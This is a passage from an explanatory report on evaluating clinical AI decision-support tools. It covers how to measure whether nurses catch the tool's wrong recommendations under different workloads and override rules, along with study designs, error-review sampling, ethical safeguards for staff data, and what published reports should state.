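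Researchers could have each nurse work one quiet shift and one busy shift, in random order. This would help with both measures, because they could compare each nurse with herself. Having the same nurse work under different override rules would be riskier, because a nurse who has spent the morning phoning for approval to override the tool may still hesitate in the afternoon, when one click is enough.

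### Moving to a live service

A nurse's job is never at risk in a simulation, and few simulations could last for months. A hospital could therefore use the simulation to choose a reasonable override rule, then study the tool in real use.

The evaluation would start with a silent trial, in which the tool runs on current patients but staff don't see its output. The hospital can measure the tool's accuracy and record what staff decide without it on quiet and busy shifts, as a baseline for each. It can also check whether the tool gets worse on busy shifts, for example because nurses enter vital signs late. Without that check, a later rise in overrides on busy shifts might look like alert fatigue even if staff were correctly rejecting worse advice.

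The hospital could then introduce the tool on a few wards at a time, in random order. In this *stepped-wedge* design, every ward eventually gets the tool, and the wards still waiting serve as a comparison. If deaths fell on all wards in the spring because there was less influenza, the comparison would help researchers avoid crediting the tool. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes a planned stepped-wedge study at Stanford of a model that predicts deterioration. The researchers intended to study the work around the model as well as its effect on patients.

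Several of the same researchers worked on a later study of 9,938 patients, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024). It found that an intervention built around a deterioration model was associated with a 10.4-point lower risk of a combined outcome of a rapid-response call, a transfer to intensive care, or a cardiac or respiratory arrest. That is a large reduction, but this was a cohort study at one hospital. If alerts brought doctors to the bedside sooner, nurses might have made fewer formal emergency calls, which would improve the combined outcome even if just as many patients had an arrest. The combined outcome also doesn't measure how often nurses rejected wrong alerts.

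A staggered design can also test override rules. Suppose twelve wards already use a tool and require a written reason for every override. Each month, two wards chosen at random switch to one-click overrides, until all twelve have switched. If the catch rate rises on wards after they switch but not on those still waiting, the written-reason requirement was probably deterring correct overrides. The hospital should also check whether the wrong-override rate rises, since the requirement may have mainly prevented bad overrides. Nurses who move between wards would make the comparison less reliable, and twelve wards may be too few to detect a modest effect.

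Hospital staffing already varies, so researchers could study workload without randomly assigning nurses to understaffed shifts, which would be hard to justify. They could match alerts to rosters and compare the same ward on the same kind of shift with different numbers of nurses. Simply comparing busy and quiet shifts could mislead, because nights and weekends also have fewer senior doctors, and managers may assign extra nurses when patients are sicker. Shifts that are short-staffed because nurses called in sick at short notice are more useful, since the absences usually have little to do with the patients on the ward, except during an outbreak that affects both staff and patients.

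### Reviewing accepted advice

Hospitals often review overrides because they already have a list of them. But a review of overrides alone can't measure the share of the tool's errors that staff catch, because the errors they missed are among the recommendations they accepted.

Suppose staff accept 9,400 recommendations in a month and override 600. Reviewers examine a random 300 from each group and find that 180 of the overridden recommendations (60%) and 15 of the accepted ones (5%) were wrong. At these rates, staff caught an estimated 360 errors over the full month and missed 470, a catch rate of about 43%. If reviewers had examined only the overrides, they would have learned that most were justified, but not that staff had missed more than half of the tool's errors.

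The same samples give a wrong-override rate of about 2.6%, because staff rejected 240 of roughly 9,170 correct recommendations.

The sample of accepted recommendations should be larger than the sample of overrides. With only 15 errors among 300 accepted recommendations, the true error rate could easily be between 3% and 8%. The catch rate could therefore be between 32% and 56%, even if the reviewers had measured the overrides perfectly. If they examined 900 accepted recommendations and again found that 5% were wrong, the range would narrow to about 37–50%.

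Reviewers shouldn't know what the tool recommended or what staff decided, or they may just agree with the tool or the staff. They should judge each case on the information available at the time. For an alerting tool, they also need a sample of patients for whom it raised no alert, because staff who don't notice that an alert was missing have also accepted wrong advice.

### Practical and ethical objections

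Planting wrong recommendations in a live hospital would endanger patients, even if a researcher stood by to correct them. The researcher might be late, and a nurse dealing with a planted error would have less time for other patients. Researchers should therefore plant errors only in a simulated ward. A hospital could repeat the simulation every year, similar to the "reliance drills" that *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes.

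In a live service, researchers can study mistakes the tool makes in normal use, as they did with the faulty scores in Allegheny County. An office that works only from files could also insert fictional applications, provided someone removes them before they affect a real person. It would have to tell staff in advance that this might happen and allow for the time they spend on the fictional files.

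Another objection is that people behave differently when they know someone is watching. A nurse in a study may check an alert that she would normally close. If observation raises the catch rate by the same amount in every group, the differences between groups are still valid. But nurses might make a special effort on busy shifts because they know the study is about workload, which would make the effect of a heavy caseload look too small. Recording decisions through the normal software for several months is less intrusive than having an observer on the ward. Researchers can also check whether behaviour changes as the study becomes routine.

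Employers usually control the rosters and alert logs, and may not want to publish evidence that staff are too busy to catch errors. Suppliers have a similar interest in keeping their tools' mistakes private. A hospital can best deal with this before it buys a tool, when the contract can give outside researchers access to the recommendations and allow them to publish whatever they find. Researchers should also publish their plan in advance, including the definition of a wrong recommendation. Otherwise, someone could change that definition after seeing the results.

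The hardest objection to answer is that managers could use the data against staff. A study that matches overrides to rosters creates the kind of record nurses fear, and replacing their names with codes doesn't reliably hide who they are. If only three nurses work on a ward at night, a manager with the roster can easily work out who rejected an alert at 3 a.m.

An outside organisation could hold the matched records and give the employer results only for large groups. Researchers would still need a code for each person, because the sample-size calculation depends on knowing which decisions came from the same nurse, but the employer wouldn't need the key linking codes to names. A written agreement should prohibit using study data in appraisals and disciplinary cases. The proposed federal limits on sharing individual override data would serve a similar purpose.

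These protections also make the study more accurate, because without them the study could discourage overrides. But if the records showed that one nurse was repeatedly ignoring real emergencies, the researchers would need to be able to break confidentiality to protect her patients. Before the study begins, they should explain to staff when they would do this and whom they would tell.

### What a report should state

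DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting early live studies of AI decision support, has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. The checklist, reprinted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, covers the tool's intended users, its planned place in patients' care, the study setting, the number of users and the evaluation of human factors. According to *New Reporting Guidelines for Healthcare AIs Released*, the developers left out users' trust because there is no commonly accepted way to measure it. Jackson and colleagues want researchers to measure trust, but a study can calculate catch rates without settling that disagreement.

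*Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* describes two guidelines for clinical trials. SPIRIT-AI covers the trial plan, including how the tool will fit into the workflow. CONSORT-AI covers the final report, including how people interact with the tool, what skills they need and what errors occur. The article recommends that radiotherapy studies document how clinicians review, override or act on the tool's recommendations.

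"Users" and "setting" are broad terms, though. A report could name its users as nurses and its setting as a general hospital without telling readers whether each nurse had four patients or nine. To let another hospital judge whether the results apply to its own staff, a report should state:

- how many patients or cases each person had, including on the busiest shifts as well as on average
- how many recommendations each person received per hour, and how long a proper check took
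- whether the study provided extra staff, training or technical help that would later end
- what staff had to do to accept a recommendation and what they had to do to reject it, including forms, approvals and typical delays
- whether managers could see individual override rates, and whether they used them in targets or appraisals
- the catch rate and wrong-override rate at each level of workload and under each override rule, with the number of wrong recommendations behind each figure

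An evaluation that describes users' training still needs to report staffing and rules. Xie and colleagues found that nurses' digital skills helped them adapt to new systems but couldn't make up for inadequate staffing or unclear accountability.

For example, a report might state that nurses caught 60 of the tool's 100 errors when they had a median of five patients, received six alerts an hour and could reject an alert with one click. A hospital whose nurses have eight patients and need a doctor's agreement to reject an alert would know that the study had not tested the tool under its conditions. It could run its own study or change its conditions before adopting the tool.
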